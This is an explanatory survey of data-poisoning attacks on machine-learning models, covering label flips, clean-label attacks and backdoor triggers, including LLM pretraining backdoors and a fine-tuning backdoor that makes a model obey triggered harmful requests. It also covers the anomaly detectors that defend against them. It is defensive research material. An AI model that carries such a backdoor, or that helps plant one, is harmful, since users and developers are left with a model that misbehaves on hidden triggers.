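# Detecting poisoned training data through anomalies in features, labels and model updates

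## What poisoned training data is and what a detector can observe

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training samples, which changes what the model learns. The damage appears later, when people use the model. Developers collect much of their data from the public web, contractors and users, so outsiders can often tamper with it. One family of defences scores every training sample by how unusual it is, and a person or program then closely examines the samples with the highest scores.

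### How a model learns from samples

A classifier sorts inputs into classes. Each of its training samples pairs an input, such as a photograph or an email, with a label that names the right class. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard account of how a neural network learns from such pairs. The network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It turns an input into a probability for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the label, and training searches for parameters that make the total loss small. At each step, the training program takes a batch of samples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change) and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. Every sample in the batch contributes to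 that step, including any that an attacker planted.

The network computes a vector of numbers at each layer between input and answer, called the sample's representation at that layer. Representations in late layers reflect content more than surface details, so those of two dog photographs can be close together even if the photographs have few pixel values in common.

An attacker can poison the data used in either stage of a language model's training. The first stage, pretraining, needs no hand-written labels. The model is trained on enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example requests and replies, which turns it into an assistant and trains it to refuse harmful requests.

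### Kinds of poisoning

Label flipping is the simplest kind of poisoning. The attacker changes labels but leaves the inputs alone, so that a handwritten 7 enters the training set as a 1. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the inputs carry no strange marks that might alert the victim. Even flipping labels at random does harm. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues did this to a spam dataset in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), and at a poisoning rate of 20% (the share of the training set that is poisoned) the classifier's error rose from about 11% to 18%.

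Other attackers design whole samples to lower a model's overall accuracy. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues sent a spam filter emails filled with ordinary vocabulary. The filter trained on these emails, correctly labelled as spam, and learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. However, the attack emails were conspicuously long. At 2% of the training messages, they contained more than six times as many tokens as all the genuine mail combined.

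A subtler attacker wants one particular input to go wrong and everything else to work. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this with clean-label poisoning, in which the label still fits the sample. Suppose the target t is a photograph of a fish that the model should mistake for a dog. The attacker takes a photograph b of a dog and searches for an image x that minimises

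‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f gives an image's representation and β sets the balance between the two terms. The left-hand term pulls the representation of x towards the fish, while the right-hand term keeps its pixels close to the dog. An honest labeller sees a dog and writes "dog". Retraining then shifts the boundary between the classes to take in the planted image, and the fish beside it ends up on the dog side too.

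In trials by Shafahi and colleagues, one planted image was enough for the attack to succeed all 1,099 times, and accuracy on other images fell by 0.2% on average. The setting favoured the attacker, since only the last layer was retrained and it had more weights than there were training images. When they retrained every layer, they needed about 50 planted images, and the attack succeeded at most 60% of the time. Newer attacks succeed more often, but their results still vary widely. Xu, Zhang and colleagues ran 900 attacks on aeroplane photographs with 1% of the training data poisoned (*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, 2026). The average attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted) was 79%. More than half of the attacks worked in every repetition, and about a sixth worked less than 40% of the time.

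A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when an input carries the attacker's trigger, which can be a pattern, a phrase or some other property. Gu and colleagues pasted a small image, such as a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, onto training pictures of stop signs and changed the labels to "speed limit". This is called dirty-label poisoning because the altered examples have wrong labels. The resulting models classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images stayed within three percentage points of that of a model trained on clean data, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. The attack also worked on a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck to it.

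Someone inspecting that training set might notice the mislabelled stop signs. A clean-label backdoor avoids wrong labels by putting the trigger only on samples that already belong to the target class, as *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes. However, the model can then learn the class from its normal content and ignore the trigger. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) addressed this by distorting the images so that they still looked plausible but were hard to classify, which left the trigger as the easiest thing to learn. *Checkerboard* (2026) avoids the computation this method needs by using a trigger from a fixed formula, which requires neither the victim's data nor a model to practise on. It outperformed earlier clean-label attacks that kept their changes to the image equally small.

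### What a detector can observe

A detector has three kinds of evidence to work with: features, labels and the effect of a sample on the model.

Features are the content of a sample, either raw (pixels or words) or as a representation computed by a model. Which kind a detector uses can determine whether it finds the poison. The dog image planted by Shafahi and colleagues looks ordinary in its pixels, but a clean model's representation places it among the fish, despite its "dog" label. Backdoors can also leave traces in a representation. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in a late layer that responded only when the sticker was present. These traces depend on which model computes the representation. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a network on their poison, the network learned to place the planted image back with the rest of its class, so the image no longer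 stood out in the deep layers.

A detector can find some poisoned examples by comparing their labels with the inputs. For example, a person or a second model can catch a stop sign labeled "speed limit". In clean-label poisoning, the labels look correct to a person, so a human checker won't find this kind of mismatch.

A detector can observe a sample's effect on the model through its per-sample gradient, which indicates how training on that sample alone would change the parameters. Two samples that look alike can change the parameters in different directions, so gradients may reveal poisoned samples that look normal. In federated training, participants such as phones or hospitals keep their data, train locally and send a server only the resulting parameter change, called the client update. The server therefore has to rely almost entirely on these updates to detect poisoning.

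The detector converts whatever evidence it uses into an anomaly score, a number that measures how far a sample departs from what counts as normal. One simple score is the distance from a sample to its fifth-nearest neighbour in a trusted reference set, a small collection of samples that someone has verified. The detector flags any sample whose score is above a chosen threshold.

Three measures describe how well a detector works. Suppose a training set of 10,000 samples contains 100 poisoned ones, and a detector flags 190 samples, 90 of them poisoned. Its recall, the share of poisoned samples that it flags, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of clean samples that it flags, is 100 out of 9,900, or about 1%. Its precision, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, is only 47%. If the other two rates stay the same, precision drops further as poisoned samples become rarer.

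### Two assumptions and three meanings of an alarm

Anomaly detection without labelled examples of attacks assumes that attacks make up a small part of the data and that they differ statistically from normal data. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Network Intrusion Detection Using Clusters* (Leung and Leckie, 2005) states both assumptions for network traffic.

The assumption that malicious data is rare does not always hold. Leung and Leckie give the example of a flooding attack, which sends so many hostile connections that they become about as common as normal ones. In a training set, poisoned samples can be rare overall but common within one class. A clean-label backdoor puts all its poison into one class, so if 1% of a dataset with ten equal classes is poisoned, 10% of the target class is poisoned. If the trigger also makes those samples resemble one another, each has many close neighbours,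 and an anomaly score based on distance to neighbours can be low.

The assumption that poisoned data differ from genuine data fails when an attacker stays close to genuine data. The clearest case is a clean-label attack on a single input, which Xu and colleagues argue leaves no trace in the overall distribution of the data. They advise defenders to identify and protect the most vulnerable inputs instead. Label flips are a milder case. Paudice and colleagues found that points with flipped labels were harder to filter out than points computed to do maximum damage, because the flipped points were closer on average to the genuine samples of their class.

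Even when both assumptions hold, a high score shows only that a sample is unusual. In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues observed that large collections of network traffic contain attacks, rare items, and the results of misconfigurations and other errors. The same is true of training data. A flagged picture of a stop sign labelled "speed limit" may be an attacker's work or an annotator's mistake. A correctly labelled stop sign half covered in snow may simply be rare, and a model for cars should learn from it. The annotator's mistake and the snowy sign are natural outliers, samples that nobody planted, and separating them from attacks requires evidence beyond the score.

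### Why small amounts matter

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for the backdoors they tried, an attacker did not need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Such a requirement would make large language models harder to poison, since even 0.1% of their training data is a huge quantity of text. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and repeated every combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

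Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as working if it raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the output text is, by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model, which was trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned samples also largely determined whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 samples.

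These backdoors were simple, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for a more complicated behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Random tokens are also conspicuous, and a real attacker would probably write something less odd. Still, the result implies that filters need very high recall. If an attacker plants 2,500 such documents, a filter with 90% recall still lets 250 through. The concern also extends beyond gibberish. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can lead to remote code execution, in which an outsider runs programs on the victim's machine.

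### From spam filters to poison filters

Detecting attacks as anomalies dates back to intrusion detection in the 1980s and was later applied to training data. Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. For each incoming email, they trained a small filter with and without that email, counted the mistakes on 50 other messages, and averaged the difference over five random draws. The defence caught every vocabulary-stuffed email and flagged no innocent ones. It missed attack emails designed to block one specific future message, because that message was not among the 50 used for testing.

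Cretu and colleagues, also in 2008, cleaned the traffic that network intrusion detectors learn from. They split about 500 hours of traffic into slices of a few hours, trained a small model on each slice, and scored every packet by the share of models that found it abnormal. Removing the packets with high scores raised the average detection rate about fivefold. The method relies on an attack staying within a few slices, so it fails when the attack runs through most of the training period.

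Paudice and colleagues combined these elements to defend classifiers against poisoning. They trained one outlier detector per class on a trusted reference set, set the threshold at a percentile of the trusted samples' scores, and discarded any new sample that scored above it. In telling handwritten 7s from 1s, an attack that computed the most damaging points raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1% at a 20% poisoning rate, and the filter brought it back to about 7%. The filter helped less against random label flips in the spam data, where it cut the error only from 18% to 15%. The computed points did more damage than the label flips but were easier to find, and their designers had not tried to hide them.

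Later detectors use richer evidence but follow much the same steps. The defender scores every sample or client update, sets a threshold, and sorts the flagged items into attacks, errors and rare cases. This sorting should come before any decision to delete a sample, correct its label or leave it in place. The last step is to test the whole process against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the detector and designs the poison to evade it.

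## Scoring samples by distance, clusters and directions in feature space

A feature-based detector treats each training sample as a point with one coordinate per feature and scores it by its position relative to other points. General outlier detectors accept raw features or representations from a pretrained model. Detectors built specifically for backdoors use the representations of a model trained on the suspect data.

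### General outlier detectors

The simplest anomaly score is a sample's distance from the centre of its class, the average of all samples with that label. It works well if the class forms a single round cluster, but many classes don't. If dog photographs form two clusters, one of close-up portraits and one of dogs running on grass, the centre lies in the empty space between them, and a strange image that lands there gets a low score.

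Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem, because it depends only on whether a sample has others close by. Paudice and colleagues compared five scores for a filter that relied on a trusted reference set. The first was the distance to the fifth-nearest trusted sample. Two others needed less computation because they measured distances to only 20 trusted samples drawn at random. The fourth, the local outlier factor, divides the density of points around a sample's neighbours by the density around the sample itself, so a sample just outside a dense cloud scores high. The fifth used a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the trusted samples and scores new ones by which side they fall on and how far they are from the boundary.

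The best score depended on the dataset. On spam, with 54 features and a poisoning rate of 20%, the most damaging attack raised the classifier's error from 11.2% to 19.5%, and the local outlier factor brought it back to 11.1%. On handwritten digits, with 784 pixels, the local outlier factor did worst of the five scores. With the threshold at the 90th percentile of the trusted scores, it left an error of 15.5%, compared with 7.9% for fifth-neighbour distance. Paudice and colleagues suspect this is because density is hard to estimate in so many dimensions.

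An isolation forest scores samples without measuring distances. It builds many trees, each of which cuts the data at a random value of a random feature, then cuts each part the same way until the samples are separated. An outlier usually ends up alone after a few cuts, so a small average number of cuts means a high anomaly score. A tight group of near-identical poisoned samples can take many cuts to separate, which lowers their scores.

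An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a sample into a short vector and then rebuilds the sample from it. After training on mostly normal data, it rebuilds normal samples well and unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. But if the training data contain enough poisoned samples, the autoencoder may learn to rebuild those well too. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) examined this risk in autoencoders that detect attacks on industrial control systems. Operators typically retrain these detectors on newly collected data. The paper found them fairly robust to poisoning, apparently more so than models for malware detection or image processing.

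### Masking and robust estimates

A defender without a trusted reference set has to estimate what is normal from data that may contain poison. Any poison shifts the mean and variance that the detector uses to score samples, sometimes so far that the poisoned samples no longer stand out, an effect statisticians call masking.

Suppose the clean samples of a class have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on some feature, every poisoned sample has the value 10, and the detector flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. If 5% of the class is poisoned, the mean of the whole class is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 2.4. The poisoned samples are 4.0 standard deviations from the mean, so the detector flags them. If 20% of the class is poisoned, the mean rises to 2 and the standard deviation to 4.1. The poisoned samples are then 2.0 standard deviations from the mean,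 so the detector misses them all.

Robust estimates resist this because a minority of samples cannot move them far. The median can replace the mean, and the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.48 to put it on the same scale, can replace the standard deviation. In the 20% case with bell-shaped clean data, the median is about 0.3 and the scaled distance is about 1.4, so the poison scores 7 and the detector flags it.

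The problem is harder with many features, because a sample can have an ordinary value for each feature but an unusual combination of them. The defender then needs a robust estimate of the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. Paudice and colleagues instead avoided masking by fitting their detectors only to trusted samples. They warn that an attacker who gets poison into those samples can also poison the detector.

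### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed a detector that needs no trusted data. A backdoored network classifies both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as speed-limit signs, but it recognises the real one by speed-limit features and the altered one by stop-sign features plus the sticker. The representations of the two should therefore form separate groups.

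The defender trains a network on the suspect data, then records the last hidden layer's activations for every training sample. Within each class, independent component analysis, a method for finding separate sources of variation, reduces these activations to ten dimensions. The 2-means algorithm then splits the class into two clusters by assigning each sample to the nearer of two centres and adjusting the centres until the assignments stop changing.

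When 10% of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, Chen and colleagues' method correctly sorted 99.97% of samples into clean and poisoned. The same procedure on raw pixels sorted 58.6% correctly. The method also reached 100% accuracy on road signs and on film reviews in which the trigger was a made-up signature. Merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one varied class barely affected the results. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network did not need to learn the differences among digits with the same label, but did need to tell them apart from the class that supplied the poison.

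Since 2-means always returns two clusters, the defender still has to decide whether either one is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

- **Relative size.** Poisoned classes split according to their share of poison, for example 85% to 15%, while clean classes split more evenly. The most uneven clean split was 70% to 30%.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. Clean classes scored at most 0.11, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09, so no threshold separated the two kinds perfectly.
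- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new model without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the removed samples. The score is the number that receive their original label divided by the number that receive the most common other label. Poisoned clusters scored 0.13 or less and clean ones 3.5 or more.

Chen and colleagues recommend reclassification, although it requires another training run. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) presents a detector for medical images that instead uses the size test, which takes less computation. It treats the smaller cluster as suspect only if it holds at most 35% of the class. With that limit, the size test would still have wrongly flagged two of the ten clean classes in the 2018 tests.

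Those tests were also fairly easy, because poison made up about a tenth or more of each target class. When poison is much rarer, 2-means may split the clean samples in half instead of separating out the few poisoned ones, because that split can reduce within-cluster variance more.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a direction instead of a cluster. Their procedure has six steps:

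1. Train a network on the suspect data and record each sample's representation R(x) at a late layer.
2. For each class, compute the average representation R̂ and subtract it from every sample's representation.
3. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector v. This is the direction in which the class is most spread out.
4. Give each sample the score τ = ((R(x) − R̂) · v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
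5. Remove the highest-scoring samples from each class. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned samples the defender expects.
6. Retrain the network from scratch on the rest.

The method works because a trigger strongly predicts the label, so training amplifies it in the representation. The poisoned samples then lie far from the clean ones in a shared direction, which increases the class's spread in that direction. Adding poisoned car images to the class "cat" raised the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The signal was too weak to detect in raw pixels.

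Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which the method must work. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class and Δ the difference between the average clean and average poisoned representations. Suppose neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The two groups are separable along v if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Separable here means that some threshold exists for which less than a share ε of the clean samples lie above it and less than a share ε of the poisoned samples lie below it. The proof starts from the covariance of the mixed class,

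Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² in the direction of Δ. If this is large enough compared with σ², the direction of greatest variance must be close to that of Δ, and projecting the samples onto it separates the groups.

The condition requires the two averages to be about 11σ apart at ε = 5% and more than 24σ apart at 1%. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can succeed when the condition fails. Even when it holds, the definition allows nearly as many clean samples above the threshold as poisoned ones.

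Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In the main results, filtering usually removed all but a few of them. In the worst case 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate fell from 74% to 2% after retraining. The method also worked on a class that mixed cats and dogs.

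Recall was high, but the procedure also removed many clean images because it removes samples from every class, including those without poison. A defender who expects up to 250 poisoned images removes 375 from each of the ten classes. Even if the 3,750 removed images include all 250 poisoned ones, precision is below 7%. The models lost almost no accuracy, but a list with 14 clean images for every poisoned one would be tedious for a human to review.

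### How poison can hide in a low-variance direction

Spectral signatures fail when the clean data vary more in some other direction than the poison varies the class in its own. Consider a class with two features, or axes. The clean samples have variance 25 on axis 1 and variance 1 on axis 2. Poison makes up 5% of the class and differs only by a shift of 4 on axis 2. By the covariance formula, the variance on axis 2 becomes

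1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 4² = 1.76

The variance on axis 1 is still 25, so the top direction is axis 1, where poisoned and clean samples look the same. Removing the highest-scoring 7.5% of samples would catch about 7.5% of the poison, no better than choosing at random.

Whitening fixes this by rescaling the data so that the clean samples have the same variance in every direction. After each axis is divided by its clean standard deviation, 5 for axis 1 and 1 for axis 2, the mixed class has variance 1 along axis 1 and 1.76 along axis 2, so axis 2 is now the top direction. If both groups are bell-shaped, removing the top 7.5% of samples along axis 2 removes about 94% of the poison and about 3% of the clean samples. The condition of Tran and colleagues still does not hold, since ‖Δ‖² is 16 and the bound after whitening is 120.

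Masking can make whitening ineffective. A defender who whitens with the covariance of the whole class divides the variance on axis 2 by 1.76 instead of 1, so both variances become 1 and no direction stands out. The defender needs the covariance of the clean samples alone but doesn't know which samples are clean. A robust estimate can approximate it.

### SPECTRE

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a detector. Robust covariance estimation needs a lot of data. In the paper's experiments, each representation had 4,096 dimensions, so estimating a full covariance matrix would have meant estimating more than eight million distinct values from about 5,000 samples. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the representations to the k directions in which they vary most, then robustly estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data and uses them to whiten all the data.

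The last step scores each whitened sample. Squared length is one possible score, but it gives the same weight to directions without any poison. The squared projection onto the top direction is another, but it misses poison that is spread over several directions. SPECTRE uses a compromise, the quantum entropy or QUE score. For a whitened sample h and the covariance matrix Σ̃ of all the whitened samples, the score is

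τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Here I is the identity matrix, and ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction. Dividing by Tr(Q), the sum of Q's diagonal entries, makes the weights add up to 1. Directions get more weight if their variance is higher than clean data should have, and α controls how much more. At α = 0 the score is the squared length divided by k, and as α grows it approaches the squared projection onto the top direction. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4 throughout, which puts about 98% of the weight on axis 2 in the two-axis example.

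No fixed k worked for every attack. With k = 20, the detector missed all the poison in at least one experiment. SPECTRE therefore tries many values. For each k, it removes the suspected samples, whitens all the data with the covariance of the remaining samples, and computes the average QUE score. A high average suggests that the removed samples were unusual, so SPECTRE keeps the k with the highest average. It also compares these scores across classes to identify the attacker's target class, so the other classes don't need filtering. It identified the right class for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

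Hayase and colleagues tested their detector on CIFAR-10, using truck images with an added coloured pixel and the label "deer" as poison. In a harder version, the attacker splits the poison into groups, each with a different pixel, then uses all the pixels together to trigger the backdoor. This spreads the poison over several weaker directions. The team measured the attack success rate after filtering the data and retraining the model.

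| Poisoned images | Trigger pixels | No filter | Spectral signatures | 2-means clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 94% | 0.4% | 82% | 0% |
| 250 | 1 | 89% | 88% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 1 | 63% | 83% | 84% | 0% |
| 500 | 2 | 99% | 91% | 90% | 0% |

With 125 poisoned images, filtering with spectral signatures made the attack more successful because it deleted genuine deer images and left the poisoned ones in place. SPECTRE removed 124 of the 125. Masking reduced this to 51 when the researchers replaced the robust covariance with the ordinary one, and without whitening SPECTRE removed none.

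The clustering results are less conclusive. Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster to filter, but then removed a random selection of its samples instead of applying the tests that Chen and colleagues recommend. The experiments also gave all three filters the true number of poisoned images, which a real defender would have to guess. Hayase and colleagues report that SPECTRE is not sensitive to how many samples it removes.

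### Combining layers with FLARE

The detectors above use a single layer and rely on poisoned and clean samples separating there. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) found in *FLARE* that the most revealing layer varies with the attack. They paid special attention to two kinds of backdoor without a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, images with the trigger are labelled as the next class, so an image of class 3 carries the label 4. In an untargeted attack, images with the trigger carry random wrong labels. With some of these attacks, poisoned and clean samples were distinct in the middle layers and overlapped in the last ones.

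FLARE collects evidence from all the hidden layers. A typical image network produces many feature maps at each layer, which are grids that show where in the image a feature occurs. The network also stores the usual mean and variance of each map. FLARE uses these to rate how ordinary each value in a map is, and keeps the lowest rating for each map. These lowest ratings form one vector per image.

After reducing the vectors to fewer dimensions, FLARE clusters the whole dataset at once instead of class by class. Its clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds regions where points are densely packed and tracks how they split as the required density rises. Clean images from different classes could form separate clusters and distort the result, so FLARE drops the last layers one at a time until the clean images form a single cluster. It then divides the data into two clusters and flags the one that persists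 over the wider range of densities. Poisoned images share a trigger, so they should form a compact group, while clean images vary naturally.

Hou and colleagues ran 22 attacks on CIFAR-10. Activation clustering had a recall below 1% on all 14 all-to-all and untargeted attacks. FLARE's recall was above 95% on 21 of the attacks and 81% on the other, an untargeted attack that warps images slightly. Its false positive rate never exceeded 0.3%.

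The main tests of FLARE used a poisoning rate of 10%, and the lowest rate tested was 2%, or about 1,000 images. SPECTRE was tested against attacks with as few as 62 poisoned images, so the two sets of results are weak evidence of which detector is better against small attacks. Raising FLARE's stability threshold from 0.03 to 0.04 increased its false positive rate from 0% to 34% on one clean-label attack. Hou and colleagues also tested FLARE against an attack designed to make poisoned and clean representations overlap, and it still had a recall of 92%, with a false positive rate of 1%. Against the newer clean-label attack in *Checkerboard*, however, both FLARE and spectral signatures had a recall of 0%.

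### Use beyond standard image tests

In 2026, researchers still use the 2018 methods, often as parts of larger systems. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* converts each spectral score to a rank within its class and averages that rank with the clustering result. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses spectral scores within a defence for federated training. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of program code. Every attack it tested had a 100% success rate, even with only 1% of the training data poisoned.

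*GradSentry* (2026), which proposes a filter for language-model training data, points out that many earlier detectors suit only images or classification. Spectral signatures, for example, compare samples within a class, but a language model's free-form replies have no classes.

Poisoned samples are also difficult to detect in network traffic, even though the data has class labels. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues studied a classifier that separates harmless traffic from that of a botnet, a group of hijacked computers. The attacker plants a clean-label backdoor in the harmless class, so that botnet traffic with the trigger is later classified as harmless.

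Spectral signatures did no better than chance. With a poisoning rate of 5%, the 1,000 highest-scoring samples contained 54 poisoned ones on average, compared with about 50 expected in a random selection of the same size. SPECTRE found 32 poisoned samples in its top 400 and usually failed to finish when set to remove more. Activation clustering never identified the poison. Severi and colleagues suspect that the small networks common in security work produce representations unlike those of large image networks.

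Their own detector uses the raw features. A decision tree picks the four most informative of about 1,100, on the assumption that an effective trigger has to alter important features. A density-based algorithm then clusters the samples labelled harmless in those four dimensions. The detector treats the largest cluster as clean and trains a model on it and the known botnet traffic. It measures the model's average loss on every other cluster, adds the clusters with the lowest loss to the clean set and trains again. The process stops when 80% of the clusters are in the clean set, and the defender discards the rest.

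For a classifier made of many small decision trees, this cut attack success rates from 51–88% to 0–6%. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on botnet traffic, ranged from 86% to 97%. Discarding whole clusters also removes rare but genuine traffic. The defender can instead keep the samples in those clusters and overwrite their most important features with values from clean samples. This raised the lowest F1 score to 91%, but let up to 11% of attacks through.

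The results were worse in two other settings. When the classifier was a neural network, discarding clusters gave F1 scores of only 46–65%. With a stealthier trigger that imitates the normal relationships between traffic features, 31–65% of the poisoned samples stayed in the cleaned training set, although Severi and colleagues note that this trigger is also a less effective attack.

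## Using verified samples to separate poison from normal variation

Samples of the same class differ for many reasons unrelated to poisoning, and these differences can be larger than the one a trigger makes. The spectral signatures method can therefore miss poisoned samples. SPECTRE's whitening helps, but it applies the same correction to every sample.

Suppose two numbers describe each photograph of a dog. The first measures how much grass is in the picture, from 0 for a close-up portrait to 10 for a dog in a field. The second is 0 unless the picture contains a trigger, which raises it to 2. If half the clean photographs are portraits and half show fields, their centre is (5, 0), and each is 5 away from it. A poisoned photograph with a moderate amount of grass, at (5, 2), is 2 away, so it seems more typical than any clean one.

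With a trusted reference set, the defender can estimate what a clean photograph with as much grass as the suspect one would look like. The average of a verified portrait and a verified field photograph is (5, 0). Subtracting this average from the suspect photograph leaves (0, 2), which is the effect of the trigger alone.

### SCAn and variation shared across classes

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, designed a targeted contamination attack that hides poison in normal variation. Its trigger works on only one source class. The attacker adds images from that class with the trigger and a wrong label, along with "cover" images from other classes with the trigger and their correct labels. The model has to learn the combination of trigger and source class, so its representation of a poisoned image keeps much of the image's original content.

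Tang and colleagues tested this on photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes. With 2% poisoned images and 0.1% cover images, the model misclassified 97% of triggered images from the source class, but only 12% of those from other classes. With 1% cover images, activation clustering could no longer reliably identify the attacked class. When set to catch 95% of attacked classes, it also flagged 77.5% of clean ones.

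Their detector, SCAn, assumes that the representation r of a sample in class t is the sum of two parts:

r = μₜ + ε

All samples in a class share the same identity μₜ, but each has its own variation ε. In face recognition, μₜ reflects whose face it is, and ε reflects pose, expression and lighting. SCAn assumes that ε follows the same distribution in every class, since anyone can smile or turn their head. The defender can therefore estimate the covariance of ε from a small clean set covering all classes, then apply it to a class that may contain poison.

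A poisoned class has two identities, one for the genuine samples and one for the planted ones. For each class, SCAn measures how much better two identities fit the representations than one does, and it flags the class if this improvement is far above the median across all classes. At the setting that caught 95% of attacked classes, SCAn flagged 0.15% of clean ones.

SCAn worked with a clean set as small as 0.3% of the training data, and it still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned. With a clean set of 1%, it began to miss attacked classes once the attacker used eight or more triggers, each aimed at a different class.

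### Beatrix and higher-order statistics

SCAn relies on a difference between the average clean and average poisoned representations, and it assumes that both groups follow a bell-shaped distribution. In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that the averages are less useful for detecting dynamic backdoors, in which each image has its own trigger. About 60% of the features they examined also failed a test for a bell-shaped distribution.

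Their detector, Beatrix, examines how feature maps behave together. Let each row of a matrix v hold one feature map from a chosen layer. The Gram matrix

G = vvᵀ

has an entry for every pair of maps, which is large when both maps are strongly active in the same places. Beatrix also computes versions in which it first raises the activations to a higher power, so that the strongest ones count most. The average Gram matrix depends on the covariance of the features as well as their mean, so it can differ between two groups with identical means.

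Beatrix uses 30 clean images per class to compute the median of each entry and the typical distance from that median. It treats any value within ten times that distance of the median as normal. A sample's anomaly score is the average amount by which its entries fall outside their normal ranges.

Ma and colleagues built Beatrix to check inputs to a model already in use, but a defender can score training samples in the same way. Against dynamic backdoors, it reached an F1 score of 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. It could still identify the attacked class with only 8 clean images, or when 5 of the 30 supposedly clean images per class were poisoned. Using medians helps limit the effect of such contamination, as it does with masking.

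### How SCR rebuilds each sample

SCAn and Beatrix compare a sample with statistics for a whole class. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, instead construct a separate clean comparison for each sample, as in the dog example. SCR stands for semantic counterfactual residualization, and it works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data. Record the late-layer features of every training sample and of 30 verified clean samples per class.
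2. Rebuild each sample's feature vector z as a weighted mix of the reference vectors c₁, …, c₃₀ from the same class. Choose the weights that bring the mix closest to z, with no weight below zero and a total of 1.
3. Subtract the mix from the sample to get the residual, r = z − (w₁c₁ + … + w₃₀c₃₀).
4. Fit a two-part mixture to the residuals in each class. One part represents clean samples and is anchored to the references. The other represents samples whose residuals share a common shift.
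5. Compare the strength of this shift across classes, and continue only with classes where it is unusually strong.
6. Score each sample in those classes by how far its residual points along the shared shift. Flag scores above a threshold set from the clean references.

The limits on the weights keep the mix within the range of the clean references. The mix can reproduce ordinary features such as grass or a side view, but it should not be able to reproduce a trigger that none of the references contain.

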